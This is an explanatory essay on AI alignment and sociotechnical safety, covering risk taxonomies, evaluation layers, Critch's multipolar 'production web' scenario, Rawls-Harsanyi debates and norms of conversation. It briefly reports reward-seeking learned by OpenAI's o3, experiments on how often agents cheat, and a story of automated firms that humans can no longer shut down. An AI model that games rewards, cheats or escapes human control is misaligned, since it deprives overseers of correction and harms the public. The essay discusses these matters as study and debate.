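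The 21 risks don't include misalignment, and none of them requires a system with aims of its own. Discrimination can even result when a model succeeds at its training objective by faithfully imitating prejudiced text. Kenton and colleagues would call this misspecification, and the term also fits misinformation. It doesn't fit malicious use, where a model makes the harm worse by doing exactly what its operator wants, or job losses, which may increase as the model gets better at its work.

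Weidinger and colleagues explicitly left out risks that depend on capabilities several years away. For some of these, they referred readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety, citing the language-agents paper as an example, although that paper also discussed existing systems. Rohin Shah made the same division when he covered DeepMind's language-model papers in issue 173 of the Alignment Newsletter in 2022. He noted that Weidinger and colleagues didn't include alignment risks in their catalogue of risks, and recommended the language-agents paper for those.

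The best argument for such a broad catalogue is that reducing one risk can increase another. Tools that detect toxic language disproportionately flag harmless text in African American English, so a developer who filters out everything they flag may produce a model that works less well for the dialect's speakers. A chatbot that refuses any prompt about the Holocaust will avoid some hate speech but also fail a pupil who wants to learn history. When DeepMind (2021) announced the paper, it warned that a narrow focus on one risk could make other problems worse.

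### Three layers of evaluation

Judging how dangerous a particular system is takes more than a list of risks. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed testing for each risk at three layers, using misinformation as their example.

- **Capability:** How often does the system produce false statements? Researchers can test this on the model alone, by comparing its answers with known facts.
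- **Human interaction:** Do people believe the false statements? This depends on who they are, what they are using the system for, and whether the product labels its output clearly.
- **Systemic impact:** Does widespread use damage public knowledge or trust in the media? This depends partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts.

Researchers can work on all three layers at once. Weidinger and colleagues gave the company that builds a model the main responsibility for testing its capabilities. The company that turns it into a product is best placed to study how people use it, and governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study its wider effects.

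They also collected the evaluations they could find up to 10 October 2023. Most of these tested capabilities, and 75% covered only text. They found four for audio and none for video. Even the better-covered risks had large gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 17% concerned bias about occupations and two genders, while religion, age, disability and social class received little attention. The team and its reviewers assembled the collection, so it may have missed studies from fields they knew less well.

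The proposal has a practical weakness, because context is slow to study. A developer can run an automated test every day, but may wait years to learn whether a product has changed trust in the news. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty and suggested using forecasts and comparable technologies as early evidence. Other researchers have nonetheless taken up the layers. For example, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), on disagreement among the people who label language data, restates them in full.

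### A medical chatbot and two dialects

Suppose a chatbot tells patients whether they need urgent care. It misses 2% of urgent cases among speakers of standard American English and 8% among speakers of African American English. If the second group accounts for a tenth of urgent cases, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%, which looks acceptable unless the groups are separated. One source of error is grammar. A patient who writes "I been had this cough" usually means that the cough started long ago and hasn't gone away, but the chatbot may interpret this as meaning that the cough is over.

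An agent-centred researcher would look for the fault in training. Perhaps the training text contained too little of the dialect, or the people who rated the answers didn't speak it. The researcher could describe the same symptoms in both dialects, compare the answers, add the missing data and test again. This is a good approach, and one fix would help patients at every clinic that uses the chatbot.

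But the chatbot isn't obviously misaligned in the agent-centred sense. Under Christiano's definition, a chatbot that tries to help but misunderstands the patient is incompetent, not misaligned. Under the 2021 definition of misspecification, whether it is misaligned depends on what the designers intended. If they meant to serve everyone, they made a mistake. If they decided that supporting the dialect wasn't worth the expense, the chatbot matches their intentions but serves the patients just as badly.

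A sociotechnical researcher would visit the clinics. Suppose that at one of them a nurse reads every conversation and catches three-quarters of the missed cases, while another clinic closed its telephone advice line when it bought the chatbot. The proportion of urgent cases that go unnoticed will be:

| | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with a nurse | 0.5% | 2% |
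| Clinic without a nurse | 2% | 8% |

With the same model, dialect speakers at the first clinic are as safe as standard speakers at the second. Hiring a nurse or retraining the model would reduce the second clinic's rate of missed urgent cases among dialect speakers from 8% to 2%. But with the nurse, they would still be four times as likely as other patients to have an urgent case missed, whereas retraining would remove the gap. So neither framing identifies the whole cause, and the best remedy depends on cost and on whether fairness or the total number of missed cases matters more.

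Visiting the clinics would also show how patients adapt to the chatbot, which a test of the model can't. People often adjust their language to suit a machine, so patients may already be writing to it in standard English. Its records would then show few failures, even though some patients struggled to describe their pain. The 2021 catalogue recommends asking people both whether they get a useful answer and how they change their wording to get one. It also points out that anti-discrimination law typically doesn't cover class or education, so some patients whom the chatbot serves badly may have no legal remedy.

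### Andrew Critch and the Production Web

Some writers on the Alignment Forum also doubted that aligning individual agents would be enough. One was Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who was chiefly concerned with human extinction. His *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) scored fields of research by how much they would help prevent it. Preference learning, which much of alignment relied on, got 1 out of 10, while fairness got 6, computational social choice 7 and accountability 8. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, also got 8, so the scores don't simply rank social topics above technical ones. Critch called the scores entirely subjective.

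Critch argued that alignment research usually concerned one person and one system, while the dangers would come from many people and systems interacting. He wanted computer scientists to anticipate what the public would demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years. A company can easily dismiss a demand for fair algorithms if nobody knows how to build them, but it has a weaker excuse once researchers have published a method.

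Paul Christiano replied with the standard argument for alignment, that developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to build systems that do things nobody wants. He argued that organisations could then use aligned systems much as individuals do, and that systems representing different people could deal with each other through markets and democracies. He agreed that improving institutions was among the most important things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

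Critch answered that giving everyone a powerful, loyal assistant might only speed up a society already heading for trouble. He said AI systems also had to fit into society, which meant that outsiders could see what they were doing and whether it was fair. He thought an existential catastrophe was more likely to come from problems of this kind than from systems misaligned with their users or creators.

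Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, illustrated the argument with a story. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster and faster, until they can operate without people. They sell cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they are doing harm. People eventually realise that this "production web" isn't serving them, but by then they depend on it too heavily to shut it down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

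Critch then retold the story twice, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers and then with banks that keep pace by automating. The ending stays the same whichever company takes each step, because competition drives every version. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had helped with the idea and posted as tkgilbert, explained that in such cases we can learn more from the structure of a market than from the choices of particular firms. He suggested looking at monopolies, regulation and unions.

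One objection was that a company with aligned AI could join the same web and compete just as efficiently, so it was unclear at what point it would use its resources against its own shareholders. This is hard for Critch to answer because his companies have objectives that don't quite match what people want, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. But protecting shareholders still leaves out everyone who owns no shares. Critch regarded the two explanations as complementary, much as chemistry and biology both describe the body, and wanted researchers to work on both remedies. Shah thought that people should mostly choose whichever topic interested them more, but guessed that technical research on intent alignment would have somewhat more impact.

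Governments now have to plan for both kinds of failure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, separates failures in how agents interact from failures in how people govern them.

### Alignment as a problem of governance

The argument reached a wider audience in July 2023, when *Science* published "AI safety on whose terms?", an editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. They argued that technical methods alone couldn't make AI safe, and that no group of experts should decide by itself which risks count and which values AI should follow. That autumn, Weidinger and colleagues cited the editorial when arguing for their evaluation layers.

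LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, turned the sociotechnical view into a definition. He borrowed it from economics, where a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager. A value alignment problem can arise when the AI system's objective differs from the principal's, or when one of them knows something the other doesn't. LaCroix sorted the causes along three axes:

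- **Objectives:** how well the system's formal objective captures what the principal really wants.
- **Information:** how well people can observe and check what the system does.
- **Principals:** how many different people have a stake in the system, and whose interests it serves.

Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others. The medical chatbot could have a perfect objective and still be unsafe because nobody can check its advice, or it could be accurate and easy to check but put the clinic's budget ahead of the patients' interests. Problems on one axis can also worsen problems on another. In predictive policing, biased arrest records give the system a poor objective and hide that fault from its developers, while the communities it harms have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concluded that institutions would have to keep managing misalignment, and that the useful question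 is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices.

This definition is much broader than intent alignment. Christiano considered the assistant aligned even though it mistakenly buys apples, but under LaCroix's definition it has an alignment problem because it lacks information about the person's tastes. The broader definition suits a regulator, who cares about bad outcomes whatever their cause, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs to distinguish an honest mistake from a system working against its user.

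LaCroix also wrote that an artificial agent has no values of its own, because its "values" are the objective function that people program. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's o3, which learned to seek reward during reinforcement learning although nobody programmed it to. Researchers therefore still need a way to discuss what a system has learned to aim at.

### Evidence for each side

Experiments can partly address the dispute over causes. Researchers can change the model while keeping the setting fixed, or the reverse. Gray Swan's comparison of models and Vaid's experiments with teammates showed that both changes make a large difference to how often agents cheat. But those results don't measure how much of the harm to patients or workers comes from the model. Researchers would have to run similar comparisons in clinics and offices to find out.

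Evidence about what caused a failure doesn't settle how to fix it, because it may be easiest to contain a bad model by adding a nurse, or to help a bad institution by improving the model. A health service could randomly assign clinics to receive a retrained chatbot, more staff, both or neither, and count the missed cases. Critch's claim is harder to test, because nobody can rerun a real economy under different conditions. Researchers could put agents that faithfully serve their owners into a simulated market and see whether competition still pushes people out. If it did, that would support Critch, though a sceptic could fairly object that the simulation left out governments that would step in.

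Disagreements about which risks are urgent are as much about forecasts as about values. In 2021, it seemed reasonable to separate observed harms from those that would require much more capable systems. Two years later, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that advances in generative AI were bringing the two sets of risks together. Some of the supposedly distant risks arrived within five years, with the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. That supports the case for preparing early, but discrimination and bad medical advice are no less urgent, since those harms were already happening and many more people now use the systems.

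Who should have authority over evaluations is the hardest question to settle with evidence. Weidinger and colleagues argued that every evaluation involves value judgments, including which harms to measure and how much error to accept. They wanted legitimate public processes to set those thresholds, and independent evaluators to keep some tests secret so that developers couldn't train their systems to pass them. It would help to know how often outside evaluators find serious harms that developers missed.

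Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, objected in a comment on Critch's 2020 post that many public demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective. Established companies sometimes capture their regulator and use the rules to keep out competitors, and voters may want to restrict activities they know little about. Filan still expected that giving more people a say would help prevent extinction, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology with less bias than its staff. That argument is weaker for the medical chatbot, since most voters don't speak the dialect it misunderstands and could easily outvote the patients who do.

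## Justice, the veil of ignorance and the experiments on it (2021 to 2023)

Rawls's veil of ignorance is a general method for choosing principles in which people don't know their own positions or beliefs. For example, a voter who didn't know which of two dialects she spoke would have a selfish reason to want a medical chatbot that understands both.

When Gabriel applied the veil to AI in 2020, he expected people behind it to ask for safety and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. He thought they might want human control partly for the sake of their freedom, because they would still know that they had lives of their own to lead.

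He also suggested, tentatively, that someone who might turn out to be poor could object to a large gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose. That would lead them to favour egalitarian principles, which call for smaller gaps, or prioritarian ones, which give extra weight to people who are badly off. The strongest version, applied to the whole world, would mean that no AI counts as value-aligned until it benefits the world's worst-off people.

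### The average or the worst-off

MichaelA disputed this step in the LessWrong review *[Article review] Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. A given sum of money usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so an ordinary utilitarian already has a reason to help the poor first. MichaelA would therefore choose a roughly utilitarian society from behind the veil. Giving extreme priority to the worst-off would take too much from everyone else, and MichaelA would probably be among them.

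Harsanyi, the economist whose theorem supports adding up preferences, had made the case at length decades earlier. He had used a device like the veil in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls did, and reached a different result. Suppose a society has n positions and the chooser has the same chance, 1/n, of landing in each. The chooser's expected utility is then

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

which is simply the society's average utility. A rational, self-interested chooser would maximise it.

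Rawls's chooser follows the maximin rule and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, thought this rule absurd as a guide to life. Someone in New York with a dull job offer there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the plane might crash, however unlikely that was.

The two rules also divide the benefits of AI differently. Suppose a country can run an AI system that allocates loans and training in one of three ways. The table gives yearly incomes under each option, in thousands of pounds, for four groups of equal size. Each person's well-being is the square root of their income, so extra money matters less to people who already have a lot.

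| Policy | Poorest group | Second | Third | Richest group | Average income | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 51 | 6.5 |
| Balanced | 25 | 36 | 49 | 81 | 47.75 | 6.75 |
| Protective | 36 | 36 | 36 | 49 | 39.25 | 6.25 |

Growth gives the highest average income, but Harsanyi's chooser would pick Balanced, because the poorest group gains more well-being than the richer groups lose. This illustrates MichaelA's point about diminishing returns. A chooser following maximin would pick Protective, which raises the poorest group's well-being by 1 compared with Balanced but lowers the third group's by 1 and the richest group's by 2. That chooser would still pick Protective if the poorest group were a single person and millions of others lost out.

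Harsanyi gave a medical example of the same problem. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Helping the worse-off patient means giving the drug to the one with cancer, who would benefit less from it.

Rawls objected that people behind the veil have no evidence about their chances, so they shouldn't use probabilities. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using them. If someone can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if the candidate loses, their choice reveals which result they treat as at least as likely. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin acts as though they were almost certain to end up at the bottom, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that.

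According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. He thought it made sense when people can't easily estimate probabilities, can live with the worst outcome of the cautious option and care little about getting more, and would find the worst outcomes of the alternatives intolerable. He later said that the lack of probabilities mattered least. People also choose basic principles for society only once, with everything at stake. People who insure their homes aren't unusually timid, and someone who would gamble away the right to practise their religion for a chance of more income doesn't take their convictions seriously. The parties must also be able to keep their agreement in good faith, which is hard for anyone who must accept a ruined life to make others more comfortable.

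This is a good argument against Growth if an income of 4 means destitution, but it doesn't favour Protective over Balanced if people can live decently on 25. Rawls used maximin mainly to defend basic liberties and a guaranteed minimum. He had other arguments for his "difference principle", which allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off.

The argument also loses some force when applied to AI, because Gabriel wanted principles that people could keep revising, and taking a chance on a rule is less reckless if it can be changed next year. Caution makes more sense for systems that could do irreversible harm or that decide whether someone can afford food.

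Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argued that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi had made a technical mistake. Rawls's version of the veil expresses ideals of autonomy and reciprocity, and Harsanyi's expresses an ideal of impersonality. If that is right, the veil can't settle the dispute, because whoever sets it up takes a side by deciding whether the people behind it may use probabilities.

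*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares an agent that maximises the average of the utilities people assign to an outcome with one that maximises the lowest. The second agent would act only to help the least contented person, which the book's discussion of Rawls acknowledges may not be politically realistic. Helping only that person could also be unjust, since they might be a millionaire. Rawls avoided this problem by measuring people's positions in "primary goods", such as rights, income and the social conditions for self-respect, which don't depend on how satisfied anyone feels.

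### AI and the basic structure of society

Rawls's principles govern the "basic structure" of society, which includes the constitution, property law, the economy and the family. Together, these institutions assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Elsewhere, the principles leave people fairly free to pursue their own aims. *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times.

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argued that the basic structure is made up of people and technology working together, and that AI increasingly shapes it. For example, courts use risk scores to decide on bail and parole, governments use algorithms to decide who gets welfare or public housing, and banks use them to decide who gets a mortgage.

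Gabriel thought such systems met both of Rawls's grounds for applying principles of justice. The first is that they profoundly affect people's lives from the start. The second is their role in "background justice", the conditions that keep ordinary transactions fair over time. Many deals that are each acceptable can add up to a society in which some people are too poor to refuse the terms they are offered. AI now influences this process. For instance, if a lender's model labels someone a risk, the lender may charge them a higher rate, which makes them more likely to default.

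Whoever deploys such a system would therefore need a justification that citizens with different moral beliefs could accept, so a company's private goals wouldn't be enough. The system would have to apply rules evenly, and its developers would have to test it before deployment and explain its performance in plain language. Gabriel also suggested adding a right to privacy to Rawls's list of basic liberties, to protect people from invasive surveillance and manipulation.

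Equal treatment at the moment of decision wouldn't be enough either. Rawls wanted people of similar ability to have roughly similar prospects whatever their race, sex or class. A hiring system that gives identical CVs identical scores may still fail this test if it rewards unpaid internships that only richer applicants could afford.

The difference principle is the most demanding. It requires comparing a system with the alternatives that could have been built, as well as with what came before. Suppose one design for a benefits office finds 1,000 destitute families who have missed out on payments, and an equally expensive design finds 3,000. The first improves on the status quo, but choosing it would still be unjust. Gabriel also denied that governments could put everything right afterwards by redistributing money, because money doesn't restore the self-respect that a badly designed system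 has taken away.

He was much more confident here than in 2020, writing that for AI in the basic structure, "the appropriate goal of AI alignment is not an open question." The question is settled only for readers who accept Rawls's principles. Harsanyi, who started from a similar veil of ignorance, would judge the benefits office by average utility. The claim that AI belongs to the basic structure is easier to accept, since a utilitarian can agree that justice applies to parole software and still disagree with Rawls about what justice requires.

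Even that claim depends on a dispute about what belongs to Rawls's basic structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes one account that includes only legally coercive institutions and another that includes institutions with profound effects. A state's parole software qualifies under both, but a private bank's credit model may qualify only under the second. Gabriel admitted that his argument was inconclusive for search engines and recommendation systems, though he thought they must at least be compatible with just institutions.

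*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) raises a more practical objection to fairness researchers' use of Rawls. His principles concern institutions and don't tell individuals how to act, and he devised them for an ideal society. An engineer whose manager wants to release a biased parole tool next month needs something more direct. Gabriel's closest answer was that technologists have "duties of deployment" to support just institutions and not subvert them. He acknowledged that turning his claims into guidelines would take more work.

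### The harvesting game

People can't really forget who they are, so Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, hid just one fact that mattered to participants in a game about harvesting trees. They reported the results in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed the choices of 2,101, after excluding those who failed a comprehension test.

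Each player worked one of four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense, and earned a larger bonus for a larger harvest. The player was in a group with three bots, which most players believed were people, and an AI helper. The player chose the helper's principle, which was either to "collect as many trees as possible" by helping in the dense fields, or to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some players chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

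Behind this veil, a player would be assigned a field at random and could expect to earn more from the helper that maximised the total. Diminishing returns hardly matter when the whole harvesting bonus is at most £1.50, so Harsanyi's self-interested chooser should have picked that helper. Most players instead chose to help the worst-off.

| Study | People recruited | Set-up | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping a choice that had become costly |
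|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the game | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with more people | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Players moved a figure around a field in real time | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Players knew that the others were bots | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | 235 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

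The odds ratios compare players behind the veil with players who knew their field. If half of the informed players would help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 means that about 72% of those behind the veil would. The estimate of 9.3 is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). Studies 2 and 3 are a better guide because they were much larger and registered in advance.

To test whether people stood by their choices, the researchers gave each player a new field after the game and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were most interested in players whose original principle had helped them but would no longer do so. Among these players in study 2, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off chose that principle again, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. For players who had chosen to maximise the total,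 only 29% and 33% of the same two groups kept their choice.

Weidinger and colleagues also asked players about their attitudes to risk and their politics, and had raters check whether players mentioned fairness when explaining their choice. In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5%, and two measures of political orientation for 2.5% and 1.0%. The researchers concluded that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

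### What the players' choices can show

The experiments give good evidence that hiding people's positions makes them more willing to help the worst-off, at least in this game. The evidence about why is weaker, because players explained their choices afterwards, and anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to call that choice fair. Mentions of fairness would then predict the choice very well even if concern for fairness had not influenced it.

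Study 4 also fits poorly with the fairness explanation. Players who knew that the others were bots still tended to help the worst-off, even though bots have no use for trees and so can't be treated unfairly. These players may have wanted insurance against getting a bad field, or may have done what seemed decent in a story about disadvantaged players. In study 5, the veil made people mention fairness more often but didn't significantly change what they chose. Removing the words "most disadvantaged" may have removed much of the effect on choices, but the analysis included fewer than 200 players, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

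The results on later endorsement have a simpler explanation than the one Weidinger and colleagues preferred. Informed players with a sparse field who chose to help the worst-off were helping themselves, so it isn't surprising that they switched when they got a dense field. Players who made the same choice behind the veil were more likely to believe in the principle already. The veil may therefore have changed who chose the principle, without making anyone more attached to it. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping the principle.

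A deeper mismatch with Rawls concerns motive. The people in his thought experiment pursue only their own interests, and their choices are fair because they don't know what positions they will hold. If the players were moved by fairness, they weren't reasoning as Rawls's choosers do, and their choices don't confirm his prediction that self-interested people would choose the safest option. Those choices would instead support a different and perhaps more useful idea, that ignorance of one's position prompts ordinary people to think impartially.

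The players also knew their religion, politics and nationality. Gabriel needed a veil that hides moral beliefs as well as social position, because he wanted principles for people who disagree about morality. The weak link between politics and the choice of principle is encouraging, but it comes from British volunteers choosing how to share out trees. No group chose a principle for a human helper, so the studies can't show whether it mattered that the helper was an AI.

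No experiment could show that helping the worst-off is right. Weidinger and colleagues accepted that evidence can inform a moral debate but not settle it. In an interview for Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, the researchers described the work as a proof of concept. They wanted further studies in other countries that tested realistic uses, such as health care, and offered a wider choice of principles.

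### More principles to choose from

The narrow choice is probably the most serious limitation, because earlier research suggests that people prefer a compromise when they can have one. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five students discuss how to distribute income before they knew which income class they would be in. A group that agreed unanimously on a principle was paid according to it. Of 34 groups, 23 chose to maximise average income above a guaranteed minimum. Only one chose to make the worst-off as well off as possible, one chose the highest average with no conditions, two limited the gap between rich and poor, and seven didn't agree.

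In the three-policy example, a guaranteed minimum of 20 would lead to Balanced, which Harsanyi's chooser also wants. The harvesting game had no such option. Its players may have wanted to protect the worst-off from a very bad result without giving them priority over everyone else.

The result also depends on what is at stake. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported that veil-of-ignorance reasoning "favors the greater good". Their participants imagined having an equal chance of being anyone affected by a dilemma, and became more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. When everyone stands to lose the same thing, a self-interested person behind the veil would choose to save the most people, because that gives them the best chance of being saved.

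As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a direct replication of the harvesting studies with new human players. Researchers have instead begun to consider whether AI systems could do some of the reasoning. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest that a method based on impartial deliberation could help identify principles for alignment and guide how AI systems reason about morality.

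Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with language models in place of the students. Of the 33 groups of models, 29 chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, the same principle that most of the human groups preferred.

But the choice varied with the model and the language. In separate tests, 14 of 33 groups built on Chinese models chose to make the worst-off as well off as possible, compared with 4 of 33 groups built on American ones. When the agents' descriptions were in English, 30 of 34 groups agreed on the guaranteed minimum, but in Spanish only 17 did and 15 reached no agreement. A developer who used models to represent the public could therefore get a different principle of justice by switching to another supplier's models, even though every agent was equally ignorant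 of its place.

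## Norms of good conversation as a standard for language models (September 2022)

*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) examines what a good conversation with a conversational agent, a system that answers prompts in natural language, would be like. It looks for standards for how these agents should talk to people. A principle of justice might determine whom a benefits office should help first, but it doesn't determine how the office's chatbot should talk to applicants.

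Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought that developers had mostly tried to align language agents by identifying harms, such as stereotypes or hateful speech, and removing them one at a time. They considered this useful but incomplete, because a chatbot could be free of every listed harm and still not be much good.

Some of the harms are also hard to define without an idea of good speech. Nearly everyone wants language models to avoid falsehoods, but a model helping a novelist write fiction has to produce them, so developers must decide what truthfulness requires in different conversations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore proposed a "principle-based approach", which starts from the norms that make conversation productive and is intended to complement the removal of harms.

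### Meaning and context

Syntax concerns whether words form a grammatical sentence, and semantics concerns what the sentence literally means. The linguist Noam Chomsky's example "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no literal sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were mostly interested in pragmatics, the study of how context and shared assumptions determine what an utterance conveys.

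In their example, a user feels bad about politics in the Middle East and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot suggests doing whatever makes the user feel better. Taken literally, that includes bullying colleagues, but almost nobody would read it that way, because people in a conversation share assumptions, called common ground, that rule it out.

About three weeks after DeepMind announced the paper, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators* that models mostly missed implied meaning unless the prompt included examples. When someone asks whether Ana is coming to dinner, for instance, the reply "She has an exam tomorrow" implies that she probably isn't.

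Models have since become much better at working out what people mean, but not at building common ground with them. People who talk for a while settle on short names for the things they keep mentioning. According to *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people and language models can both develop such conventions, but not with each other.

### Five kinds of utterance

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used a scheme from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle to sort utterances by what a speaker does in making them. Each kind of utterance has its own test of validity.

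| Kind | Example | Test of validity | Advice for a conversational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive: describes the world | "It's raining" | Does the statement match the facts? | No general objection |
| Directive: tries to get the listener to act | "Seek out therapy immediately" | Would the action achieve its end, and does the listener have reason to want that end? | No general objection |
| Expressive: expresses a state of mind | "I'm so angry right now" | Is the speaker in that state? | Be wary, with some exceptions |
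| Performative: changes something by declaring it | A head of state declares war | Does the change happen? | Avoid in most contexts |
| Commissive: commits the speaker to a future action | A promise to help if your bicycle breaks down | Does the speaker keep the commitment? | Probably avoid without lasting memory or the means to act |

So a developer can't judge everything a chatbot says by whether it is true. The test for directives also separates good advice from merely persuasive advice. A chatbot that talks someone into a loan they don't need has got them to act, but towards an end they have no reason to pursue. Deciding what someone has reason to pursue raises again the dispute between wishes and interests from Gabriel's 2020 paper.

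Expressives are hard to test because doing so seems to require that the machine has a mind, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel took no position on whether it could have one. They allowed exceptions, such as a therapy agent saying "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and the patient knows they are talking to a machine.

The advice on performatives depends on whether the speaker has authority, which chatbots usually lack. But people can grant it to them. If a shop lets its chatbot approve refunds, the chatbot approves a refund by saying "Your refund is approved." The advice therefore fits the chatbots of 2022 better than it fits machines in general.

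The categories also overlap. "I'll be here whenever you need me" is a promise, and to a lonely user it is also a declaration of affection. A filter that sorted sentences by grammar would detect only one of the two.

### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice held that conversation is cooperative. Under his cooperative principle, each contribution should be what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He spelled this out in four maxims:

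- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Listeners rely on these maxims to infer what speakers leave out. Mentioning Ana's exam answers the question about dinner only because the listener assumes the remark is relevant.

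Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought there was a good initial case for building agents that follow the maxims, but they also thought the maxims don't settle what to say. A cook who asks how long to boil an egg wants a number, while a chemistry student may want an explanation of how proteins set. What counts as "adequate evidence" also differs between a journal article and two scientists trading hunches.

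Following the maxims doesn't guarantee good answers in other respects either. *Not What, But How* (2026) examined fairly small language models on questions about different countries. The models' answers mostly did well on quality but were too long. How well an answer followed the maxims had little to do with whether it described a culture from the outside or generalised about its people.

The cooperative principle also presupposes a purpose that both sides accept. Suppose a customer wants to cancel their phone service, but the company's chatbot is meant to retain customers. A special offer is relevant to the company's purpose but gets in the way of the customer's. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledged in a footnote that some conversations aren't cooperative, but they based their account on cooperative conversations.

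### Ideals for science, democracy and fiction

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the maxims more specific content by proposing discursive ideals, which are norms of good speech for a particular kind of conversation. They derived each ideal from what people in that kind of conversation are trying to achieve, and worked through three cases.

Scientists try to explain, predict and control things. Their conversations therefore call for epistemic virtues, such as fit with the evidence, simplicity, internal coherence, consistency with other knowledge, and accurate prediction. *In conversation with AI* (2022), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary of the paper for DeepMind, gives the example of an agent that should report the distance to the star Proxima Centauri only after checking the figure against the facts.

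The virtues can conflict, as when a complicated curve fits a set of data points better than a straight line but is harder to understand. The right balance depends on the setting, since a school textbook can simplify where a research paper can't.

Science also involves value judgments. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Heather Douglas used the example of toxic chemicals. If regulators demand overwhelming evidence before they call a chemical toxic, they will rarely mislabel a safe one, which benefits manufacturers, but will more often miss a dangerous one, which harms users. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted conversational agents to be able to explain such judgments when necessary.

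The revised paper adds the example of Galactica, a model that Meta trained on 48 million scientific articles, textbooks and other sources. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, in November 2022, because the model produced incorrect, racist and sexist text in response to some prompts.

In democratic discussion, people with different beliefs try to live and make decisions together. The main virtue of such discussion is civility, which the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun described as communicating respect, tolerance and consideration. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and removed it within a day for its obscene and inflammatory messages. Tay failed the standard of civility regardless of whether its statements were true.

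Conventions of civility can themselves be unjust, as when a caste society demands displays of deference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore tied agents to the values that civility should express, and not to whatever counts as polite locally. How much those values demand depends on the theory of democracy:

- On a liberal view, democracy adds up individual interests, so there are few limits on acceptable speech.
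- On a republican view, citizens share a commitment to the common good, which supports stricter norms.
- The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal in which nobody with something relevant to contribute is left out, everyone has an equal voice, people can speak honestly without deceiving others or themselves, and the procedure contains no coercion.

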